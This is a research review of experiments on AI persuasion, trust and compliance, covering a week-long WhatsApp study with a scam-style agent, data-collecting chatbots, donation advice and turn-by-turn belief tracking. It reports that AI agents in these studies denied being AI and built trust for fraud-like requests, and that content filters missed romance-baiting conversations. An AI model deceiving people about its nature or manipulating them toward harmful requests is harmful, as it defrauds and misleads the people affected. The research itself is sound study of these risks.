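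Researchers should ask about trust and willingness before the conversation as well as after it. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) did something similar with shopping choices, randomly assigning 576 Americans to talk to one of four animated characters, use a text chatbot or have no conversation. Participants chose between more and less sustainable products before and after, and 287 of them returned about two months later. All four characters increased sustainable choices, while the text chatbot did about as well as no conversation. But participants only clicked on products and bought nothing, so even these choices are closer to stated willingness than to real purchases.

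In a better version of the SEAR study, targets would never play the attacker and would learn the full purpose only afterwards. They would also be asked about specific requests with different levels of risk, such as "Would you answer a call from this person?", "Would you enter your email password on a page this person sent you?" and "Would you lend this person £100?" A system that made people more willing only to answer the call would be much less worrying than one that made them more willing to enter their password.

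Finally, the researchers would later make one of the requests for real, in a harmless form, and record each person's answer and action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, included this step in a study of real petitions. They asked participants whether they wished to sign, then counted only those who completed the form on the petition's website. A study of trust should put the willingness questions to only a random half of the targets, because someone who has just said "I would answer" may pick up the phone to be consistent. If nine out of ten people who said "definitely" then answered the call, researchers would have some reason to believe similar answers about requests they can't safely stage. Answers might still predict action less well for a request to send money, where saying yes is just as easy but acting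 on it costs far more.

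## Observed compliance: what people did when asked

Observed compliance is what a target does in response to a real request. Because an ethics board has to approve the request, researchers have mostly tested small favours.

### What the target stands to lose

Installing a harmless app is the least serious form of compliance, because it takes only a few minutes. Disclosing personal facts is usually more serious, because nobody can take a fact back. The harm depends on the fact. A fraudster can do little with your favourite sport, but a good deal with your date of birth and the name of your bank. Giving money is the most serious, because the loss is certain and immediate. This order is only rough, because a bank password is worth far more than a £1 donation.

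People decide whether to comply with a request based on how risky it seems, which may be much less risky than it is. Someone who installs a malicious app, for example, usually believes it is harmless. An experiment that asks participants to install a harmless app can therefore imitate that attack quite well, provided that they have the same reasons to be suspicious as a real target would. The experiment is much less like a request to invest one's savings, which most people would think about for longer.

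Compliance with one request is also weak evidence that people will comply with another. After each conversation, Akbulut and colleagues asked for one commitment that cost nothing and one that seemed to cost part of the participant's bonus. On public policy, people who had talked to the model were more likely to offer to sign a petition than people who had read cards, but not more likely to donate. On finance, they were more likely to invest some of their bonus, but not more likely to ask for a meeting with a financial adviser. On health, the conversations did not significantly raise either kind of commitment. Cost alone can't explain this pattern. One possible reason is that participants might get back double what they invested but would get nothing back from a donation.

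A short conversation with an AI can be enough to get people to agree to a small request. In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues had people talk to an AI for about seven minutes. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing required a name and an email address. In the first experiment, donations to the organisation behind the petition rose by only 8p on average. But the AI was trying to get signatures, not donations, so the comparison exaggerates how much harder it is to get money.

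The same study gives researchers a reason to observe behaviour instead of asking about opinions. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation remains possible, but measuring only opinions would have given a researcher little basis for choosing the version that got people to act.

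### A week of texting with two partners

Gressel and colleagues tested a small request after a much longer acquaintance. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks, and 22 finished. The researchers report that the other ten withdrew for lack of time or interest. The finishers were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most with a university degree.

The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would text with two people for seven days, but one of the two was an agent. The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on WhatsApp with each partner, using text only. Both partners followed a daily plan based on the methods of romance-baiting fraudsters, but kept the conversation platonic. The human partners came from the first author's university and had received six hours of training. The agent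 wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, kept a record of earlier days, and denied being an AI if asked.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, and the agent recommended a productivity app. Participants then rated both partners on the trust questionnaires before learning that one was an AI.

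### Trust ratings and message counts

Since everyone had texted with both partners, Gressel and colleagues could compare each person's two ratings. The agent scored higher on every scale:

| Scale | Difference (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall trust score | 0.64 | 0.007 |

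The paper labels these effect sizes *r*, the usual symbol for a correlation, but the numbers match the average difference between a participant's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For the overall score, 0.64 times the square root of 22 gives a test statistic of about 3, which corresponds to the reported p-value of 0.007. If the differences follow a bell curve, about three in four participants trusted the agent more than the human.

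The results for reliableness and online trust were not statistically significant at the 0.05 level, though 22 people may have been too few to confirm a smaller advantage. The strongest result was for emotional trust, the scale closest to what a romance-baiting fraudster needs.

The WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports average overall scores of 3.78 out of 5 for the agent and 3.31 for the human partners. Together with the p-value, this 0.47-point difference implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the agent's advantage could be barely noticeable or quite large.

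Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. Gressel and colleagues describe this as nearly twice as many as the human partners received, but those shares imply about 2.3 to 4 times as many. They interpret the imbalance as greater interest in the agent. Availability may be part of the explanation, because the agent had no other work and wrote again when a conversation lapsed, while the human partners took part during their regular working duties. The agent may therefore have won more trust simply because it had more contact with participants. That would be just as useful to a fraudster, but it makes it harder to tell whether the agent's messages were better or just more frequent.

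### Ten installations against four

Participants met the agent's request 46% of the time and the human partners' request 18% of the time. In a group of 22, that is about ten people compared with four, so the difference is about six installations.

Gressel and colleagues call the agent's rate "significantly higher" but report no statistical test. They also don't report how many people installed both apps, and the result of the appropriate test depends on that number.

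Only people who installed exactly one of the two apps provide evidence about which partner was more effective. Suppose that all four people who complied with the human also complied with the agent. Then six people installed only the agent's app and nobody installed only the human's. If the partners were equally effective, each of these six people would be as likely to install the human's app as the agent's, and the probability that all six would install the same partner's app would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

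If nobody installed both apps, ten people installed only the agent's and four only the human's. A split at least as uneven as ten to four is quite common in 14 coin tosses, with a probability of about 0.18. The possible results are:

| Installed both | Only the agent's app | Only the human's app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
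| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 |

The difference is statistically significant only if the overlap was complete. If the two installs were independent, about two people would have installed both apps, giving a p-value of 0.11. The real overlap might be higher, because some people readily agree to requests, or lower, if people who had just installed one app found a second request tiresome or suspicious. The agent may well have been more effective, but the published numbers don't establish it.

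Even a significant difference wouldn't show that trust caused it, because Gressel and colleagues don't report whether the ten people who installed the agent's app were the ones who trusted the agent most.

### Other explanations for the difference

The agent recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a game. In an earlier version of the paper, Gressel and colleagues explain that the agent's character claimed to have helped improve the productivity app, first mentioned it on the fifth day, and asked the participant to review it on the seventh. People may be more willing to help a friend with a project than to try a game. The researchers told Greenberg that they used different apps because two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. They could still have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the request by swapping the apps for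 half of the participants, with the human partners telling the same story about the productivity app.

The human partners were also beginners. Greenberg writes that the researchers describe the human texter as "an expert in romance scams", which is hard to reconcile with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that their partners lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people who run scams under threat, and that real fraudsters would probably do better. The study therefore shows that an agent can compete with briefly trained university staff, but not that it would outperform a professional.

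Other features of the study probably raised compliance with both partners. According to the instructions in the earlier version, the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think a link from them was safe and may even have thought the request was part of the study. Dana, the stranger from an online forum, would not have this advantage. But the instructions also told participants not to send or request links, so the agent's link may have made some of them more cautious.

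Gressel and colleagues argue that their results may understate the danger, because university participants are probably more familiar with technology than typical fraud victims. They may be right, but the reassuring setting biases the results toward overstating the danger, and the study can't show which effect is stronger.

The study also differed from real life by requiring 15 minutes of conversation a day, when many people would stop replying to a stranger. The researchers note that participants often wrote for longer than they had to, but concede that the study can't show whether an agent could keep someone's attention in the first days, when it is easily lost. The ten withdrawals make this even harder to judge, because if people who disliked the conversations were more likely to leave, the 22 who stayed were unusually receptive.

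Gressel and colleagues address the low stakes by writing that the 46% reflects "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". They defend the short duration by noting that the trust-building stage only has to prepare the victim for a senior fraudster, who then asks for the money. Asking someone to install an app is a reasonable test of whether they will follow a friend's suggestion, but it can't show how many of the ten would have invested £1,000.

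### What fraud operations do with AI

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of the 145, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in 34 interviews. All 34 interviewees reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. In a few operations, workers were trying out AI to write opening messages or answer several victims at once.

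Nobody reported an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage, let alone the whole fraud. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a commercial model. The researchers said in Greenberg's article that some operations also make money by demanding ransoms for their workers.

Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, as models become cheaper and the police put more pressure on the compounds where the workers live. The interviews partly support this forecast, since they show that operations already use AI and want to cut costs. But they are poor evidence on whether any operation is already fully automated, because the researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and an operation that had replaced its workers with agents would have few workers to interview.

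The interviews also affect how to interpret the texting study, which compared an agent with people who, as far as the paper describes, had no AI assistance. If human fraudsters now write with ChatGPT, the most relevant comparison is between an agent working alone and a person with AI assistance. Such a person might be as attentive as the agent and better at improvising, though probably more expensive.

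### Why content filters missed the conversations

Developers can use content filters to screen the messages their systems receive and send. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, the Moderation API from OpenAI, and Perspective from Google. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long conversations that covered first contact and trust-building, because for ethical reasons they didn't want to send real victims' conversations to these services. Human experts checked 40% of these. The researchers also generated 250 conversations of each of three other types. A conversation counted as flagged if any message in it triggered the filter.

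| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three filters correctly detected a romance-baiting conversation. Every flag on these conversations was a mistake, including those counted in the 18.8%. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

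The OpenAI and Google filters mainly look for abusive language and missed every other scam too, so their failure isn't specific to romance-baiting. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands, but didn't flag a week of kind messages. A filter that examines single messages can hardly do better at this stage, because the fraudster hasn't asked for anything yet. If it flagged sympathy and daily greetings, it would also flag messages between most friends.

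Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of investments. They did not build or test this software. It would fail if a person took over before money came up and continued the conversation elsewhere, because the model's provider would see only the friendly part.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the study did not reflect its current safeguards. The company had since added fraud detection, and its newer model Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this test probably included the appeal for money. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the model responds earlier, when the conversation looks innocent.

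Another safeguard is for a model to admit that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human character to play and asked each model five direct questions, 20 times per question. None ever admitted to being an AI. In later tests that Greenberg describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did either. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 did when the questioner said that it was unethical to deceive people with AI. When simply asked, Claude never admitted it, and ChatGPT did so in fewer than half of the conversations.

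### Disclosing personal facts

In the texting study, trust and compliance were both higher for the same partner. A larger experiment on personal information found a different pattern. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to different chatbots. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that most versions had instructions to collect personal facts. There were four kinds of chatbot:

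- an ordinary chatbot without such instructions
- a direct chatbot that openly asked for personal facts
- a helpful chatbot that dealt with the user's question before asking
- a sympathetic chatbot that also offered understanding and emotional support

The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most information, with no significant difference between them. The sympathetic chatbot collected less than either, but more than the ordinary one. Yet participants trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and significantly more than the direct one. If trust were the main cause of disclosure, the direct chatbot should have collected less than the sympathetic one.

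Much of the gap in disclosure between the ordinary chatbot and the other three is probably because the ordinary one rarely asked for personal facts, while the others asked about equally often. People tend to answer questions asked in conversation. Over 90% of those who talked to one of the three data-collecting chatbots disclosed something, but only 24% gave any details on an optional form that Zhan and colleagues tested as an alternative.

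Trust may have affected how honestly people answered more than how much they disclosed. Participants were more likely to report giving false or incomplete information to the direct and helpful chatbots. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of these reports against the records of Prolific, where they had recruited the participants, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one. Some participants openly said they had invented the name they gave.

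Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the clear winner because it collected information without arousing much suspicion, but which approach is better depends on what an attacker needs. A fraudster who needs one correct date of birth might prefer the sympathetic chatbot, while someone who wants a rough profile of many people might do better with the direct one. The totals include false answers, so the direct chatbot's lead in true facts must be smaller than it looks, but the paper doesn't report how many true facts each version obtained.

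Participants mostly disclosed mild facts, most commonly their age, hobbies and country. They disclosed their health or income less often. They had also already given Prolific some of the same details. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can collect everyday personal facts in one conversation, but it can't show whether sympathy would help a chatbot obtain information people normally guard, such as a password.

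### Giving money

A donation experiment separates trust from compliance even more clearly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97. Before the draw, each participant decided how much of the prize to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Everyone knew whether their advisor was supposed to be an AI or a person, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

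The study had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisors. The comparison of donations uses only the 423 who made a decision.

Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisors, at 5.64 against 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference is 0.92 standard deviations. They also considered its advice more rational and more convincing. One reason may be that the AI simply put more into the conversation, with an average of 525 words compared with about 65 from the human advisors. Yet the donations did not differ significantly:

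| Advisor | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

Average pledges moved in the opposite direction from the trust ratings. This may be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice is about −£10 to +£1. A large increase in generosity is therefore unlikely, but a moderate decrease is possible. The stakes were real but smaller than £97 suggests, because someone who pledged £50 gave up only a chance of getting £50.

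Maier and colleagues did not tell either kind of advisor to persuade anyone. They described the decision to the model and asked it to stay on topic, and gave the human advisors similar instructions. When advisors suggested an amount, the averages were almost the same (£36.7 for the AI and £35.9 for the humans), so the more trusted advisor wasn't recommending anything different. The experiment shows that a large difference in trust need not change behaviour by itself, but it can't show whether people would part with money if a trusted AI asked them to.

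The AI also tended to go along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged it. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested little more than a third of that. An agent told to raise as much as possible would probably be less accommodating. In the charity trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI that asked for real donations outperformed professional canvassers.

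## Turn by turn: when belief and trust move within a conversation

A donation or an installed app shows how a conversation ended, but not which message persuaded the person. Most studies of persuasion have the same limitation because they measure people's opinions only before and after the conversation. To find out when people change their minds, researchers also have to ask for their opinions during it.

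### Same end point, different paths

Suppose that Amira and Tom each talk to a chatbot that argues for banning cars from the town centre. Both rate their agreement with the ban from 0 to 100 before the conversation and after each of the chatbot's four messages:

| | Before | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Tom | 30 | 65 | 60 | 54 | 50 |

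A before-and-after study would record the same 20-point rise for both. But Amira's agreement was still growing at the end, so a longer conversation might have moved her further. Tom's agreement peaked after the first message and then fell, and by the next day he might be back at 30. If the chatbot had asked for a signature after its first message, Tom would have been more likely to sign than Amira.

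A series of ratings like this is a belief trajectory. To average over many people, researchers also need a score that takes account of which side the persuader was on, since a fall in agreement is a success for a persuader who argues against the ban:

change score = (rating after − rating before) × direction

The direction is +1 if the persuader argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against. Suppose Leila starts at 80 and the chatbot argues against the ban. If she ends at 65, her score is (65 − 80) × (−1) = +15. If she ends at 90, her score is −10, because she has moved away from the persuader's position.

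### The PersuasionTrace conversations

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a web platform called PersuasionTrace to record how participants' beliefs changed during a conversation. It analysed 255 completed conversations, each with a different participant in the United States. The persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, argued for the statement if the participant's first rating of their agreement was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. Participants rated their agreement again after each of GPT-5's messages, which were at most 300 characters long. Most conversations lasted four turns, counting a message and its reply as one turn, with a limit of ten minutes.

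The largest group, of 106 people, discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job. Another 32 discussed standard debating topics in writing, and 24 did so aloud. All three groups moved significantly further towards the persuader than a control group, which discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The remaining 84 people all discussed the same statement and also answered questions about related beliefs.

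The control group matters because the rule for choosing sides can produce positive change scores without any persuasion. Suppose your opinion hovers around 50, and you answer 60 the first time and 50 the second. GPT-5 argues against the statement because you started above 50, so the drop counts as +10. If you had first answered 40, GPT-5 would have argued for the statement, and your rise to 50 would also have counted as +10. The control group's ratings fluctuate in the same way, so researchers can subtract this effect, but the group had only nine people, too few to measure it precisely.

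### Two groups or one

Moore and colleagues used k-means, a method that groups similar data, to look for patterns in the trajectories of the 84 people who discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid". One group of 44 people barely moved, with an average change score of 0.039. The other 40, whose average was 0.437, moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted partly back and levelled off. The paper appears to use a 0-to-1 scale here, so these averages correspond to about 4 and 44 points out of 100.

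The average over all 84 people is about 23 points, which describes neither group well. A before-and-after study could have found the difference between the groups, but the trajectories also show when people's ratings changed. If people who change their minds mostly do so early, the final rating understates how far they moved at their peak, and extra messages may achieve little.

However, k-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the data contain natural groups. If the 84 change scores followed a single bell curve with an average of 23 points and a standard deviation of 25, cutting that curve in the middle would give two halves with averages of about 3 and 43, very close to the reported results. The study therefore doesn't show that people are either persuadable or stubborn. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping depends largely on how far people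 moved overall, and that they would need more data to distinguish finer differences in timing.

Some of the drift back may also be an artefact of the sorting. A person who gives an unusually high rating early is more likely to end up in the group that moved, and their next rating will probably be closer to their usual opinion. Averaging the trajectories of all 84 people without sorting them would avoid this problem.

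Starting opinions explain part of the difference between the groups. At least 54 of the 84 people began at 65 or higher, so GPT-5 mostly argued against the statement. People with higher starting ratings were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because a rating of 95 can drop further than a rating of 55.

### Appeals to logic, emotion and character

Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain kinds of appeal were associated with more persuasion, using Aristotle's three categories: logos (facts and reasoning), pathos (emotion) and ethos (the speaker's authority or character). Another language model, GPT-5.1, scored each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 in each category. The researchers averaged these scores for each conversation and compared them with the change score, adjusting for the participant's starting opinion.

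Among the 32 people who discussed standard topics in writing, higher ethos scores were associated with less persuasion (b = −0.097, p = 0.048). When a conversation's ethos score was one standard deviation higher, the participant moved about 10 points less on the 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 points less to almost no difference. The estimate for logos was nearly the same size (−0.091) but not statistically significant, so these data don't show that appeals to character work worse than arguments.

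With three categories to test, there is roughly a 14% chance that at least one will be significant even if none has any effect. Chance is a less likely explanation here because ethos was also associated with less persuasion in a second dataset, 750 older debates that Francesco Salvi and colleagues had collected (−0.161, p = 0.031). The statistical model was different, so the sizes of the two numbers can't be compared. In the group of 84, however, ethos did not significantly predict who moved. Pathos did, but it had almost no association with persuasion among the 32.

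Even if the association with ethos is real, the appeals to character may not have reduced persuasion. GPT-5 adapted its messages to the participant, so it may have cited its credentials when the participant was already resisting. The ratings after each message could help settle this because they show whether agreement fell before or after an appeal to character, but averaging over the whole conversation discards that order.

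It is also unclear whether the participants knew during the conversation that their partner was an AI. The paper says in one place that they knew in advance, and in another that the researchers told them afterwards. This matters for ethos, because a claim to have years of experience is much less believable from a chatbot than from a person. Appealing to credibility also doesn't necessarily make a persuader credible, and someone who keeps mentioning their own honesty may seem less honest for it. Moore and colleagues measured agreement with the statement, not trust in the persuader, so their result doesn't show that trust is useless for persuasion.

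### Whether repeated ratings change the result

If you have just given a researcher a rating of 40, you may hesitate to say 70 a minute later. Moore and colleagues mention this risk, but they report no comparison with people who gave ratings only before and after the conversation.

Yearsley and Pothos (2016) tested a similar effect directly in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, recruiting 450 people for one experiment and 581 for a second. Participants read about a murder suspect, whom most initially considered innocent, and then saw twelve weak pieces of evidence against him. Some judged his guilt again only at the end, while others also judged it along the way, in some cases after every piece.

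The researchers measured the share of people who answered "innocent" every time. If judging had no effect on opinions, this share should fall as the number of judgements rises, because each judgement is another chance to answer "guilty", if only by mistake. In the first experiment the share generally rose, although it dipped when people made the most judgements. In the second it fell with one intermediate judgement, then recovered with more. Frequent judgements therefore tended to slow the change of opinion.

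Yearsley and Pothos explain this with mathematics from quantum theory, without assuming that the brain is a quantum system. In their model, each judgement resets a person's opinion to match the answer they have just given. In the simplest version, the probability of answering "innocent" at all of N judgements is

cos²ᴺ(γ / N)

where γ is the total strength of the evidence. If the probability is 50% with a single judgement at the end, it rises to 73% with two evenly spaced judgements and 86% with four. A simpler explanation is that people want to be consistent. Participants had to justify each answer in writing and then saw a reminder of it, which probably made them more attached to it than a quick rating on a slider would.

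Evidence from ordinary surveys points to a smaller effect. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reran six political experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether participants gave one answer or two in each experiment. Asking twice reduced the measured effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) had found no significant reduction in six smaller experiments, but the later study had far more data to detect one.

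Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because it roughly halved the statistical uncertainty. They also found that placing the two questions close together did not shrink the measured effect further, which is reassuring for a conversation with a rating every minute or two. But they tested only one additional answer, and PersuasionTrace participants give several. Rating yourself after every message probably makes your opinion move somewhat less, but it could also make it move more, since repeated questions may suggest that the researchers expect it to change.

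Researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants for ratings throughout the conversation and the other half only before and after. The test would need a large sample. If change scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 390 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that such a test can easily miss a real distortion. They took data from an experiment in which about 450 people answered two versions of a question, one after the other, and artificially lowered one group's second answers by 0.20 on a three-point scale. The standard test for an effect of the first question on the second still found none. Liu and Zhang recommend calculating how large a hidden effect would have to be to overturn the study's conclusion.

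Researchers could also avoid most of the problem by asking each person for only one rating during the conversation, at a randomly chosen turn. With enough people, this shows how the average rating changes from turn to turn, but not how any individual's rating changes.

### A model of trust from one turn to the next

The PersuasionTrace ratings concern belief in a statement. For trust, the most explicit turn-by-turn account is a pair of equations that Yu and colleagues include in their description of PhySE, the system that suggests what an attacker with smart glasses should say. The equations treat trust as a latent quantity, meaning one that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from what people say and do. The first describes how trust changes:

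next trust = (1 − λ) × present trust + λ × gain − penalty

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, determines how quickly new impressions replace old ones. The gain is how much trust the latest exchange supports, judged by signs such as agreement, hesitation or enthusiasm in the target's reply. The penalty represents suspicion, for example after the persuader contradicts itself. The original equation also includes random variation.

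The second equation gives the probability that the target complies with a request:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = trust weight × trust − difficulty

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. When trust exactly offsets the difficulty of the request, x is 0 and the probability is 50%. Yu and colleagues also allow for other influences, such as time pressure.

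Suppose that λ is 0.3, every exchange has a gain of 1, and trust starts at 0. Suppose also that the trust weight is 4 and the request has a difficulty of 2. After three good turns, the persuader makes a slip that costs 0.5:

| Turn | Calculation | Trust | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.51 | 51% |
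| 3 | 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.66 | 65% |
| 4 (slip) | 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 | 0.26 | 28% |

A single slip reduces the chance of compliance from about 65% to 28%, slightly below its level after the first turn. Each good turn also adds less trust than the last (0.30, then 0.21, then 0.15), and trust can never exceed 1 in this example.

The equation also implies that targets forgive quickly, since trust is back at 0.64 after two more good turns. That may be realistic after a clumsy remark, but it is much less plausible after you discover that Dana, your friend from the online forum, is a computer program. To represent a lasting loss of trust, a researcher would have to reapply the penalty at every later turn or extend the equation.

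All the values in this example are illustrative. Yu and colleagues report no fitted values, so their paper doesn't show whether, after a real slip, a persuader would lose half its accumulated trust or almost none. The equations describe how the system is supposed to choose its suggestions, and the user study did not test them as a theory of trust. The study's questionnaire covered trust before and after the conversation, but not at each turn. PhySE recorded its own assessments during the conversations, but these are guesses based on the target's replies and can't show whether the target felt that way.

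Without fitted values, the first equation is compatible with very different results. In Jones and colleagues' study of consistently wrong assistants, participants' reliance did not grow from round to round, and it fell when they learned that the advice had been wrong. If reliance reflects trust, the fall looks like a penalty. The lack of growth fits the equation if participants started with as much trust as the conversations could support, though it seems to contradict the example above.

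To estimate λ, researchers could have the persuader make the same harmless mistake in a random half of conversations and ask for trust ratings afterwards. Suppose trust is 20 points lower in that half immediately after the mistake and 14 points lower one turn later. The gap has shrunk to 70%, so 1 − λ is 0.7 and λ is 0.3. It would be best to ask each target only once, because someone asked after every message whether they trust their partner may start to wonder why.

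The second equation requires real requests of varying difficulty, made at randomly chosen turns, with a record of who complied. If the persuader asks only when the target seems friendly, the people who receive a request will differ from those who don't, and researchers will learn little about what happens when trust is low. Researchers would also need trust ratings from the same people, because trust has no natural unit in these equations. Doubling every trust value and halving the trust weight gives the same chances of compliance, so a trust level of 0.66 can't be interpreted until researchers tie it to a questionnaire answer.

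## Relationship or argument: which one persuades

If you install Dana's app after a week of friendly messages, the friendship may have persuaded you, or Dana's reasons for installing it may have. You might also have needed both, or either might have been enough on its own.

To tell whether the relationship or the argument persuades people, researchers need to know how much the result changes when only the relationship changes, and how much it changes when only the argument does. The relationship includes rapport, liking and trust, while the argument includes the facts and reasons the persuader gives.

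### The case for each

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that the ability to build trust and rapport makes AI models more persuasive, and that a persuader can use that trust for honest arguments or for manipulation. Romance-baiting operations put a lot of labour into building trust, which suggests that fraudsters also find it persuasive. But a fraudster has no honest case for a fake investment, so this is weak evidence about what works for a persuader with good arguments.

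How people see a speaker seems to affect how persuasive they find it. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it 6.8 points less persuasive and lowered its warmth rating by 5.0 points, compared with a group that did not receive this disclosure. The loss of warmth may not have caused the drop in persuasion, however, because people who know a chatbot is meant to persuade them may also examine its arguments more critically.

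The case for argument is that people change their minds when they learn something relevant they didn't know. A language model can answer almost any objection with a fact, and much faster than a person can. If this explains why models persuade, friendliness mainly keeps the conversation going. Moore and colleagues' negative result for appeals to character fits this view, although it was only a correlation.

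### AI against expert persuaders

To find out whether AI could beat skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in 2025 and 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders were:

- random laypeople from Prolific
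- the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people
- canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers
- elite debaters, who chose the ten issues and received pay for about eight hours of research

All except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
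|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters used a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly.

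The researchers then made the AI write shorter messages and respond more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second. Under the restrictions, it wrote about 55 words and took about 92 seconds, much like a debater. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

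### Why the researchers credit information

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it provides. They counted fact-checkable claims, such as a figure for the number of accidents on a road. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers no longer found a significant difference between AI and humans.

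Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Restricting the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, but lowered those of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 to 7 points.

Information is therefore a likely explanation, but the design doesn't rule out others. The restriction cut the number of claims, but it also shortened the messages, made people wait and left them feeling less understood. To isolate the effect of information, the researchers would have had to vary the number of claims while keeping message length and response speed the same.

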